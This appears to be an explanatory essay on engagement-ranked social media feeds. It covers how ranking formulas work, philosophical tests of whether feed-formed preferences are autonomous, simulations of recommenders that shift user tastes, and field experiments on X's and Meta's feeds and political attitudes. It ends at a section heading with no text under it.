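# Engagement-ranked feeds and the autonomy of the preferences they form

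## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what makes a preference one's own

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees on a platform. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X all depend on one, as do Netflix and Spotify. On social media the result is a feed, the run of posts or videos shown when someone opens the app. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed starts with the items the software expects to draw the most engagement from that user. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to this kind of ranking in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with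 staff from seven large platforms. The switch had a clear commercial rationale, since users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

Someone who spends an hour a day with an engagement-ranked feed may come to like, believe or do things that she otherwise would not. Whether this happens is a factual question. Even if it does, there is still a philosophical question about whether the resulting preference is her own, so that other people ought to respect it. Parents, teachers and friends also shape what people want, and few would say that someone's love of football is not her own because she picked it up from an older brother.

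### From millions of posts to one screen

Platforms keep most of their code private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together a common four-stage design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. In moderation, automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or mark them to be ranked lower. Candidate generation then narrows what may be millions of items to about 500, using a method that needs little computation but is less precise, such as selecting recent posts from followed accounts or running a small copy of the main ranking model. Ranking gives each remaining item a score. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole so that one news story or one prolific friend doesn't fill the top of the feed. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, lowers the score of successive posts by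 the same author.

The scoring is where engagement comes in. For each user and each post, machine-learning models estimate the probability of a like, a comment, a share and so on, and the system adds these estimates up after multiplying each by a weight. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosopher's study of feeds and authenticity, prints the simplified formula that Thorburn and colleagues use as an illustration:

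Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Dwell time is the time a user spends looking at an item, measured here in minutes. Suppose, using invented estimates, that a neighbour's photograph of her garden competes with an angry headline about a politician for the top of one person's feed.

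| Term | Weight | Garden photo: estimate → points | Angry headline: estimate → points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.80 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 1.00 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0 → 0 | 0.02 → −0.12 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 → 0 | 0.10 → −0.70 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.01 → −0.10 | 0.10 → −1.00 |
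| Total | | 0.85 | 0.53 |

On engagement alone, the headline scores 2.35 and the garden 0.95. The penalties narrowly reverse that order. If the clickbait detector had scored the headline 0.05 instead of 0.10, its total would have been 1.03 and the garden would have ranked second.

Real formulas have the same form but more terms. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a post through the code that X published in 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 candidates, drops anything older than 48 hours, and uses a model to estimate 15 engagement probabilities for each post. By default, the score of a reply from someone the viewer does not follow is multiplied by 0.75 twice, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. The release omits the actual weights, and all 30 default to zero. In documentation from the 2023 release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. X has since rebuilt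 the system around a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, but it still uses a weighted sum. According to X (2026), the model also predicts whether the viewer will block, mute or report an author, and those actions carry negative weights.

### Why the forecast rests on other people

A platform has to estimate how likely someone is to comment on a post she has never seen. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that the basic method is to look at how similar users responded to similar posts. The software can judge similarity between users from whom they follow and from their age, language or location, but past behaviour matters most, largely because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the 20-second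 videos, leaves a record of more than half a million reactions.

The system does not need a description of what the videos are about. Two users count as similar if they engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts count as similar if many of the same users engaged with them. Narayanan's toy example is a grid of users and videos in which some people like funny videos, some like informative ones and some like both. An algorithm can recover two hidden attributes from the ratings alone, corresponding to "funny" and "informative" but unnamed, and use them to predict how a user will rate a video she has not seen. The categories it finds can be sensitive. Black Netflix users noticed that the service was showing them thumbnails with Black actors, some of whom had only minor roles, though Netflix had never asked users their race.

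Brown compares this reasoning to an insurer's. If people with a certain record tend to do something, a person with that record will probably do it too. As with insurance, the forecast works better for the group than for the individual. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and that even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. A high score is therefore a prediction of what a person will do, based mostly on what other people did, rather than a direct measure of what she wants.

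Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement." Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms also give substantial weight to quality scores, which rate an item independently of who is looking at it. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months, and then rose. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also asked users about individual items ("Is this post worth your time?") and trained models to predict the answers. The predictions were only modestly accurate, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

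This makes experiments harder to interpret. A study that moves people from an engagement-ranked feed to a chronological one usually removes some quality scoring along with the engagement predictions, so any difference it finds can't be attributed to the engagement predictions alone.

### What behaviour shows, and what people say

Economists distinguish between a person's revealed preferences, which they infer from what she does, and her stated preferences, which she reports when asked. An engagement-ranked feed relies on revealed preferences, but the economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that behaviour is a poor guide to what lies behind it. Someone who sees a smoker light up cannot tell whether he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

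Brown applies the point to a man who scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. He may like such videos and want more, or this one may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have been hate-watching, or his wife may have started talking to him. The platform records the same twelve seconds in every case. Asking him would help, though few people answer surveys, and some who do describe the viewer they would like to be.

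### What a feed might change

Tastes, beliefs and habits do not always change together. A taste is a liking for something, such as cooking videos or a style of music. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that crime is rising in her city. A habit is something she does without deciding to, such as opening the app whenever she is in a lift. She can keep checking a feed out of habit long after she has stopped enjoying it. Unlike tastes, beliefs can be false. Political attitudes combine likes and dislikes with beliefs, since dislike of a party usually rests partly on beliefs about its supporters.

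A feed-formed preference is a taste, attitude or habit that a person would not have, or would not have as strongly, without exposure to an engagement-ranked feed. The term covers more than preference shifts, which are changes in what someone likes or wants. Suppose a man who never followed chess now watches it every evening. This may be discovery, where the feed only introduced him to a game that already suited him. Or he may always have wanted a hobby he could share with his daughter and learned from a video that her school has a chess club, in which case he has new information but the same wants. Or the supply may have changed, so that the feed stopped showing him snooker, chess was the next best thing, and he would go straight back if snooker returned.

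Researchers can check for the change in supply by offering the same options to people who have had different feeds, and for information by telling everyone the same facts. Discovery is harder to rule out. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. She describes this as learning something about herself, and there is no good reason to override her account. But Brown also accepts the psychologists' finding that people construct some preferences only when a question prompts them, and in those cases the feed may have had no settled liking to uncover. Discovery is even harder to distinguish from the formation of a new preference when platforms show users unfamiliar material to find out whether it interests them. Narayanan notes that this exploration may also lead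 people to acquire new interests.

### Whose preference is it?

If a feed has changed what someone wants, one way to decide whether the new preference is autonomous, or her own, is the endorsement test: on reflection, does she approve of having it? The idea owes most to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who observed that people have desires about their desires. A man may want to keep scrolling and also want not to have that desire. The latter is a second-order desire, and if he acts on the desire to scroll anyway, he is, in Frankfurt's phrase, "estranged from himself". The preference can be for anything, so a taste for bad television passes the test if its owner is happy to have it. But approval can come from the same source as the preference. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that theories of this kind usually count some manipulated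 people as autonomous, and that Frankfurt's version also counts an addict as autonomous if he is willing to let his craving guide him.

Under the history test, a preference is autonomous only if it arose in an acceptable way, for instance through a process the person would not reject on learning of it. A preference formed through good teaching would pass this test, but one implanted by hypnosis would not. Cases in between are harder to judge because every preference has causes that its owner did not choose. Bonicalzi and colleagues doubt that theorists can easily separate the causes that defeat autonomy from ordinary influences without being arbitrary. They read John Christman and Alfred Mele as combining concerns about history and endorsement, so that autonomy requires both endorsement and the ability to put one's motives in perspective and change one's mind.

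A third view holds that autonomy also requires adequate options. Its defenders, who often call it relational autonomy, object that the other accounts consider a person's mind but not her circumstances. A sixteen-year-old may approve of her attachment to an app, and may have formed it without being manipulated, while her whole class arranges its social life only there. Feeds create some of these circumstances, and the law can change them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. Whether this option is an adequate alternative depends on whether people know about it and what they give up by using it.

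### Three senses of deference

Deferring to a person's preference can mean treating it as a reason to leave her alone, as evidence of what is good for her, or as something a system should try to satisfy. If a man watches gambling streams until two in the morning, his friends may have no right to take his phone. It hardly follows that the streams are good for him, and a designer who agrees that nobody should stop him can still doubt whether the feed should show him another.

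Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish acting autonomously from having the right to be treated as an autonomous person. A voter misled by fake news may not be choosing autonomously on that occasion, but she keeps the right. So a preference that fails every test above does not automatically license anyone to interfere with it. Failing those tests more easily undermines the case for treating the preference as evidence of welfare or as a goal for software.

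The kinds of research on feeds differ in which of the tests they can inform:

| Kind of evidence | Endorsement | History | Adequate options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal models and simulations | No bearing | Ways in which a shift could arise | Effects of a narrower menu, under the model's assumptions |
| Field experiments | Only if researchers also ask whether people approve of the change | Whether the feed was among the causes | What people do when they get a different feed |
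| Behaviour compared with stated wishes | Direct, where the questions concern what people want to want | Little | Whether people can act on their wishes |
| Audits and platform records | No bearing | What the system promoted, and for what purpose | What it showed and what it left out |
| Surveys of users' knowledge | Whether approval is informed | Whether people object on learning how the feed works | Whether people know of the alternatives |
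| Research on adolescents | Whether young users approve of their own use | How early the influence began | The social cost of leaving |

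## Models and simulations of feeds that change what users like

Software that is rewarded for each click can get more clicks by finding items that suit the user better, or by showing her items that change her so that she clicks more readily on what the platform offers. Nobody at the company has to intend the second result, and the software does not have to represent taste. It is enough that accounts shown certain items early on clicked more often later, and that training picks up the pattern. Since about 2019, computer scientists have used mathematical models and simulated users to work out when this would happen. Their results show what could follow from particular assumptions about people and software, but do not measure what happens on Facebook or TikTok.

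### Why the horizon matters

Suppose a user clicks on cooking videos (topic A) with probability 0.6, however many she sees. She clicks on true-crime videos (topic B) with probability 0.5 at first, but each one she sees raises that probability by 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.9. If a feed shows her only one of the two topics, the expected clicks are as follows:

| Showings | Clicks from A | Clicks from B |
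|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| 40 | 24.0 | 31.8 |

A short-horizon, or myopic, system ranks each item by the predicted response to that item alone. It always picks cooking, because the predicted response is 0.6 clicks for cooking and 0.5 for true crime. The user never sees true crime, so the taste for it never grows. A system that maximizes total clicks over 40 showings instead shows true crime to build that taste. It falls 0.3 of a click behind over the first five showings, catches up by the eleventh and finishes 7.8 clicks ahead.

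Engineers build long-horizon systems with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. They control the horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, a click one step ahead counts as 0.9 of a click now, and a click two steps ahead as 0.81. If the showings went on for ever, true crime would be the better choice in this example at any factor above about 0.84.

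This calculation doesn't make the new taste suspect, since a piano teacher who puts a pupil through months of scales also accepts boredom now for enthusiasm later. The calculation also doesn't distinguish between a user who is acquiring a new taste and one who is discovering a taste they already had.

Tastes can change under a short horizon too. If true crime had started at 0.61, the myopic system would have shown it every time and still moved the user to 0.9. With a long horizon, the system also gains from the change itself, so it has an incentive to cause it and will give up clicks to do so.

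### Predicting a shift before it happens

To avoid such changes, a company would have to predict them before it released a new ranking system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this from records that platforms already keep.

Their model represents a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value of the item to her, written u·x, which is high when the item matches her preferences. At each step the feed offers a selection and she picks one item, with a probability proportional to

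(share of such items in the selection) × exp(β × u·x)

β sets how closely the user's choices follow her preferences. At zero her preferences have no effect on what she chooses, and at high values she nearly always chooses the best match. What she saw may then change her preferences, by a rule the researchers do not claim to know.

The logs record the feed's selections and users' choices but not users' preferences, which must be inferred. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to take a user's history and produce a probability distribution over her current preferences. The choice formula converts this distribution into a forecast of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until its forecasts fit users' actual choices. To simulate a new feed, the researchers let it make a selection, draw a simulated user choice, add both to the history and repeat. Many such runs give a spread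 of future preferences. The method needs logs from a variety of past feeds because the new feed will create histories unlike any in the network's training data.

Predicting how a feed will change users' preferences does not show whether the change is unwanted. Carroll and colleagues do not define unwanted changes, but choose a few "safe shifts" that they trust and flag any feed that takes users far from them. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another is how her preferences would have changed under a feed that chooses items at random, which they call "natural preference shifts". To measure the departure from a baseline, they calculate how much the items she chose under the feed being evaluated would have been worth to her with the baseline preferences. For example, if a feed has turned a lover of long documentaries into a fan of prank clips, her choices will score badly by her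 initial preferences even though they suit her current ones.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 records of ten steps each. Preferences were directions on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. They drifted towards tastes that were convenient given what they expected the feed to offer. Users also chose more consistently when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a feed could raise engagement by moving them there. The table gives average totals per user when the researchers trained and scored the feeds with full knowledge of the simulated users.

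| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-horizon feed | Long-horizon feed | Long-horizon feed with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon feed drew the most engagement and crowded users into one region far from where they began. Judged by their initial preferences, their new choices were worth roughly nothing. The short-horizon feed pushed them the same way, though less far. The penalised feed kept users much closer to both baselines. Its high total is expected, because training rewarded that total. The more informative result is that it lost about 30% of engagement compared with the unpenalised long-horizon feed. YouTube followed a 0.5% dip in watch time for months, so a company like it would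 probably not consider this loss slight, as Carroll and colleagues do.

A real platform would have to rely on the network's estimates instead of the true values. When Carroll and colleagues used those estimates to score the unpenalised long-horizon feed, its total came to 8.91, when the correct figure was 6.33. The estimates still ranked that feed below the penalised one, which is the comparison a designer would most need. But the score was too high for the feed that had changed users' preferences most, and a company relying on an absolute threshold could have approved it.

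### Loops without a long horizon

The short-horizon feed in that simulation changed users' preferences even though it had no incentive to. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues had already studied when this can happen in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They treat a user's interest in an item as a number that changes each time she sees it, and call the interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value. They prove that this is certain in the long run if the feed keeps showing the item and each showing, on average, strengthens strong interests and deepens strong dislikes. People who tire of what they see too often do not meet these conditions.

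Jiang and colleagues simulated five ways of choosing five items at a time. Each click moves the user's interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item, and each missed click moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The user's interests became extreme fastest when the system served the items in which her interest grew quickest. The second fastest was a system that knew her current interests perfectly and always served the top five. Two standard algorithms that mix favourites with experiments were slower, and random selection was slowest, though it also led to extremes eventually. Better prediction therefore made the problem worse in this model, even though the perfectly informed system was only giving the user what she liked best at the time. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues suggest a steadily growing supply of new items, with a limit on how often the feed shows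 any one of them.

A feed can also narrow without any change in taste. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of a film recommender that learns only from ratings of films it recommended. It can incorrectly infer that two people have the same preferences and then recommend the same films to both. Someone who saw only the recommendations might wrongly conclude that the two viewers' tastes had become more alike.

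Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study the opposite case, in which the software treats tastes as fixed while its own recommendations are altering them. Each recommendation draws the user's preferences a little way towards the item:

new preference = old preference + β × (item − old preference)

Here β is the user's sensitivity, which shrinks over time because early experiences tend to count for more. The system estimates her preferences from her responses and favours the items it predicts she will like. The parameter a controls how strongly it favours them. When a is zero, the system chooses at random, and when a is very high, it almost always shows the predicted favourite.

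The user's preferences can stabilize only where the system's estimate of them is correct. At that point, its predictions would be equally accurate on average whether the feed had discovered those preferences or produced them. This makes it hard to treat a feed's accurate predictions as evidence that it serves tastes people already had.

Users' long-run preferences depend on a, which is how strongly the system favours its predicted winners. When a is high, users can end up with different preferences, each for the item that the system settled on early for them. When a is below a threshold set by the range of items, all users end up with the same preferences, whatever they liked at the start.

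### Incentives that return

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that it is hard to guarantee that a feed stays short-sighted, which might seem an easy way to remove at least the incentive to change people. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. On a platform, existing users may develop new interests, or some kinds of user may leave and others take their place. Either change can make clicks easier to predict.

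They began with a small game in which one move gives a larger reward now and the other gives a larger reward in the next round. A learner that receives credit only for the present round should always take the immediate reward, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added an outer layer of selection by training many copies in parallel and periodically replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often gave up the immediate reward for the later one. Each copy was still training on immediate rewards alone, but those that happened to favor the later reward did better and were copied more.

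The same selection had a similar effect in a toy news recommender, in which seeing a story always increases a reader's interest in its topic. When 20 copies of the learner competed on how accurately they predicted clicks, readers' interests changed faster and further than with a single learner. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so tests of weaker systems would not have revealed it. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the environment, and that their finding is how much the selection added to it. Rotating the copies among separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from its own influence, solved the problem in the game but not in the news recommender.

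Many companies choose between versions of a ranking model by testing them on users. A team that keeps whichever version has the highest engagement after three months is selecting for long-run engagement, even if every version ranks posts by how likely they are to get the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not model such a team, so it is an open question whether this selection pressure would be strong enough to matter.

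Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, consider systems deliberately designed to optimize over a long horizon. They compare the actual system that training produces with the one it would produce if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two would recommend different things in any situation, the actual system is exploiting what they call user tampering. This definition separates feeds that change users as a by-product from feeds whose choices depend on that change.

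In their simulation, a system recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five users range from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user begins with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and 0.1 for each of the others. The researchers assume that seeing a post from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75. They cite studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

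For the left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, but which made them more likely to click the left-wing posts it recommended afterwards. Tampering was apparent for every user except the centrist. The strategy works like the one in the true-crime example, except that it relies on provocation instead of familiarity, and a user who learned of it would have much better grounds for complaint.

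### What the simulations leave open

All of these models depend on a hand-written rule for how people change, and the rules conflict. If a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her preferences move to the right in Lankireddy and colleagues' model but further left in Kasirzadeh and Evans's. Either rule may hold for some people and some material, but the choice of rule determines which feeds look dangerous. Carroll and colleagues come closest to avoiding this problem, because their network learns the rule from data. They still needed a rule to simulate users for the test, which they adapted from an earlier economic theory of how people choose their preferences, and they picked a setting in which a long-horizon system would benefit from shifting people's preferences. They say that the results may not carry over to real users or to every real platform.

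The word "preference" also covers several different things in these models. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and Carroll and colleagues count whatever lies behind a momentary choice as a preference. The models would therefore treat a new taste for crime videos, a new fear of burglars and an unwanted habit alike, although the user would want different responses to them.

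Simulated users are usually passive as well, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. In one of the cases it analyses, the recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on such a person's opinion. How many people behave like this is an empirical question, and presumably depends on whether they notice that a feed is influencing them. There is still little research in which both users and recommenders adapt. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) traces one of the first frameworks of this kind to 2021. That framework had a single user and a simple recommender. In it, opinions became more extreme and extreme opinions brought more engagement, which made the opinions more extreme again.

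It is unclear how far ahead live systems optimise. Carroll and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning by YouTube and Meta, with significant gains in performance, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to integrate it. These reports establish commercial interest, but not how much of any feed the technique controls or whether its horizon is an hour or a year. The ranking code that X has published suggests a short horizon, since each of its 15 engagement probabilities concerns the viewer's response to the post being scored. But the release left out the weights, and a company could choose those by their effect on how many users are still active months later. Sparr (2022) simulates deliberate attempts to shift political beliefs in the thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, but states that the work does not prove that this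 is happening or even feasible with current technology.

There is some evidence that the loop between behaviour and recommendations operates outside simulations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign led to lasting changes in engagement, apparently because the recommender adapted to what users did during the campaign. This supports the models' link from behaviour to later recommendations, but it doesn't show whether users' tastes changed too.

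### No feed leaves preferences alone

Every claim that a feed has changed someone's preferences compares them with what they would have been otherwise, so it needs a defined baseline. If the baseline is a feed with no influence, then in the true-crime example it must be the feed that never shows true crime. But withholding the topic is also a decision about what the user will come to like. A feed that alternated the two topics regardless of clicks would show true crime 20 times in 40, and by the end her probability of clicking on it would be 0.9, the same as under the click-maximizing long-horizon system.

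Carroll and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their own baselines. Starting preferences are easy to define, but a system that targeted them would push people to stay as they were when they joined. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics on her own. A feed tied to an old model of her would keep showing her very little political content.

The random feed allows for change, but it is also an imperfect baseline. Carroll and colleagues introduce it as a substitute for an unobtainable ideal, a user who could take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. Random selection removes the recommender's bias, but the user still sees only a small sample of whatever people happened to upload. In their simulation, users with a random feed drifted towards the opposite region from the one into which the engagement-driven feeds pushed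 them. Under the rule of taste change that Lankireddy and colleagues use, a purely random feed brings every user's taste to the average of all the available items, and nothing of her original taste survives. It would be odd to call that path natural and treat departures from it as interference. A different rule would give a different result, so we can't judge whether a random feed is a good baseline without first knowing how tastes change.

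A chronological feed is not neutral either. It gives the most space to whoever posts most, and a user may have found some of the accounts she follows through the platform's suggestions.

Krueger and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by leaving the system with no incentive to change preferences, rather than giving it an incentive to preserve them. They prefer this because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument, and a system that preserved existing preferences would hinder such changes. Their proposal needs no baseline, but it addresses only the system's incentives, and the myopic feeds in the simulations changed users' preferences even though they had no incentive to do so.

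Later work makes the comparison more precise but does not settle on a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, as one possible preference about how preferences change. It measures the shift against a reference system, but says that the right reference depends on cultural and developmental context and that minimal intervention is suitable in some cases.

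Researchers can measure changes in taste against almost any reference point, as long as they name it. If they report that people's tastes changed relative to a chronological feed, readers will understand the comparison. A designer who penalises departures from a reference point must also justify choosing it. A 14-year-old's tastes will change under any feed, and anyone who calls one course of change safe needs a reason to think that the resulting tastes would be better for her, or more truly hers.

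## Field experiments on political attitudes

In a field experiment, researchers choose the baseline. They randomly assign users of a real platform to different feeds, then compare the groups weeks or months later. Because the assignment is random, the groups should start alike on average in age, politics and temperament, so a sizeable difference afterwards probably comes from the feeds.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political party and toward the opposing one. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). To compare results across different questions, they express them in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the answers are. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

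### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let its users choose between "For you", a feed that the company's algorithm selects and ranks, and "Following", a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used that choice to run an experiment without the company's help. Through the polling firm YouGov they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76% were already on the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% on the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last.

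Since people started from different feeds, this amounts to two experiments. About half of the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed switched it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) where the paper includes them. For the attitude questions, a positive number means a more conservative answer.

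| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
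| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No effect of switching off is statistically significant at the 5% level. For the combined index, the reported P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. The experiment would therefore almost certainly have detected a reversal as large as the shift from switching on.

Of the participants who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched it on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, though the interval is wide (1.8 to 13.0).

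Most participants used the feed they were assigned. Among those who installed a browser extension that checked this, 89% were on their assigned feed, and 85% of the whole sample said they had used theirs always or most of the time. The main estimates compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, and the estimates for those who complied are very similar.

The shift in attitudes came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The null result on partisanship and affective polarization is precise, but about two thirds of the people behind it are Democrats. The composite measure covers only 1,059 of the 2,659 Republicans and independents, presumably because someone without a party has no "own side" to rate. The null is therefore weaker evidence about the group whose other views changed.

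"For you" reorders posts from followed accounts, hides some and adds others from accounts the user has never followed. When Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts in each feed, they found that the algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts from news organizations, 27% more from political activists, 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts. As in other comparisons with a chronological feed, predicted engagement may account for only part of the difference, and the researchers say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. Elon Musk had bought the company the year before, though an earlier study had found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 favoured right-wing content. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist not involved in the study, suggests that the conservative drift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement when conservative posts drew a lot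 of it (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). If so, the same kind of ranking could push users in a different direction in another country.

### New accounts or different people

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to accounts that users discover through the algorithm and start following. Posts from these accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users still see them after leaving the algorithmic feed.

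The researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was also 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) in the chronological feeds that X would have shown the switchers if they had gone back. No such difference existed before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on which accounts people followed.

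This is good evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It is weaker evidence that follows keep attitudes in place, because nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers infer persistence by combining results from one group, whose members followed new accounts over seven weeks with the algorithm, and another, whose members had used it for an unknown time and whose views did not change when they left it. The effect on follows is also modest, since seven weeks with the algorithm led only about four in every hundred people to follow a conservative account when they would otherwise have followed none. If follows explain why long-standing users did not change their views, then either those follows built up over a much longer period or they strongly influence the people who have them.

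The rival explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from people who accept the default. The chronological group was slightly older, whiter and better educated, and more of its members used X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not reweight for traits they had not measured, such as "autonomy or desire for control". Perhaps people who had chosen to avoid the ranked feed react more strongly when they are put on it, while the typical default user would have reacted little to a switch in either direction. In that case, switching the algorithm off changed nothing because it had little effect on default users in the first place.

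If follows are the reason for the difference, most of X's users may hold views that the algorithm influenced years ago and that no later switch of feeds will reveal. If the reason is that different kinds of people were on each feed, the result applies mainly to a minority of users. The participants here all used X already, and those on the chronological feed had chosen it, so many had presumably seen the algorithmic one before. An experiment that put a random half of new users on the algorithmic feed, and later took some of them off it, would do much to decide between the two explanations.

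### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the largest experiments of this kind were those that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. In one, they replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. Other experiments in the series, which removed reshared posts or showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, also had no detectable effect on polarization.

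Meta's chronological-feed experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off for people who were already used to it. Many took its null result to mean that feed algorithms had little direct political influence. The X study also got a null result when it switched the algorithm off, but it tested switching the algorithm on as well, which the Meta experiment did not.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether have produced somewhat different results. Deactivating Facebook accounts in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivation before the 2020 election lowered participants' reported net votes for Trump, though not by enough to meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues take this as support for their mechanism, since someone who leaves the platform also loses the accounts she follows. The support is rather indirect,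 because she also loses her friends' posts, her groups and the advertisements, and gains time for other things, any of which could affect her politics.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the Facebook study's conclusions did not account for temporary emergency changes to the news feed algorithm. Meta made these changes after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the comparison group used the modified algorithm for part of the experiment. The criticism applies most directly to the study's findings about misinformation, but it is also a reason not to treat the null result on attitudes as conclusive about Facebook's ordinary feed.

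### Changing what the ranking promotes

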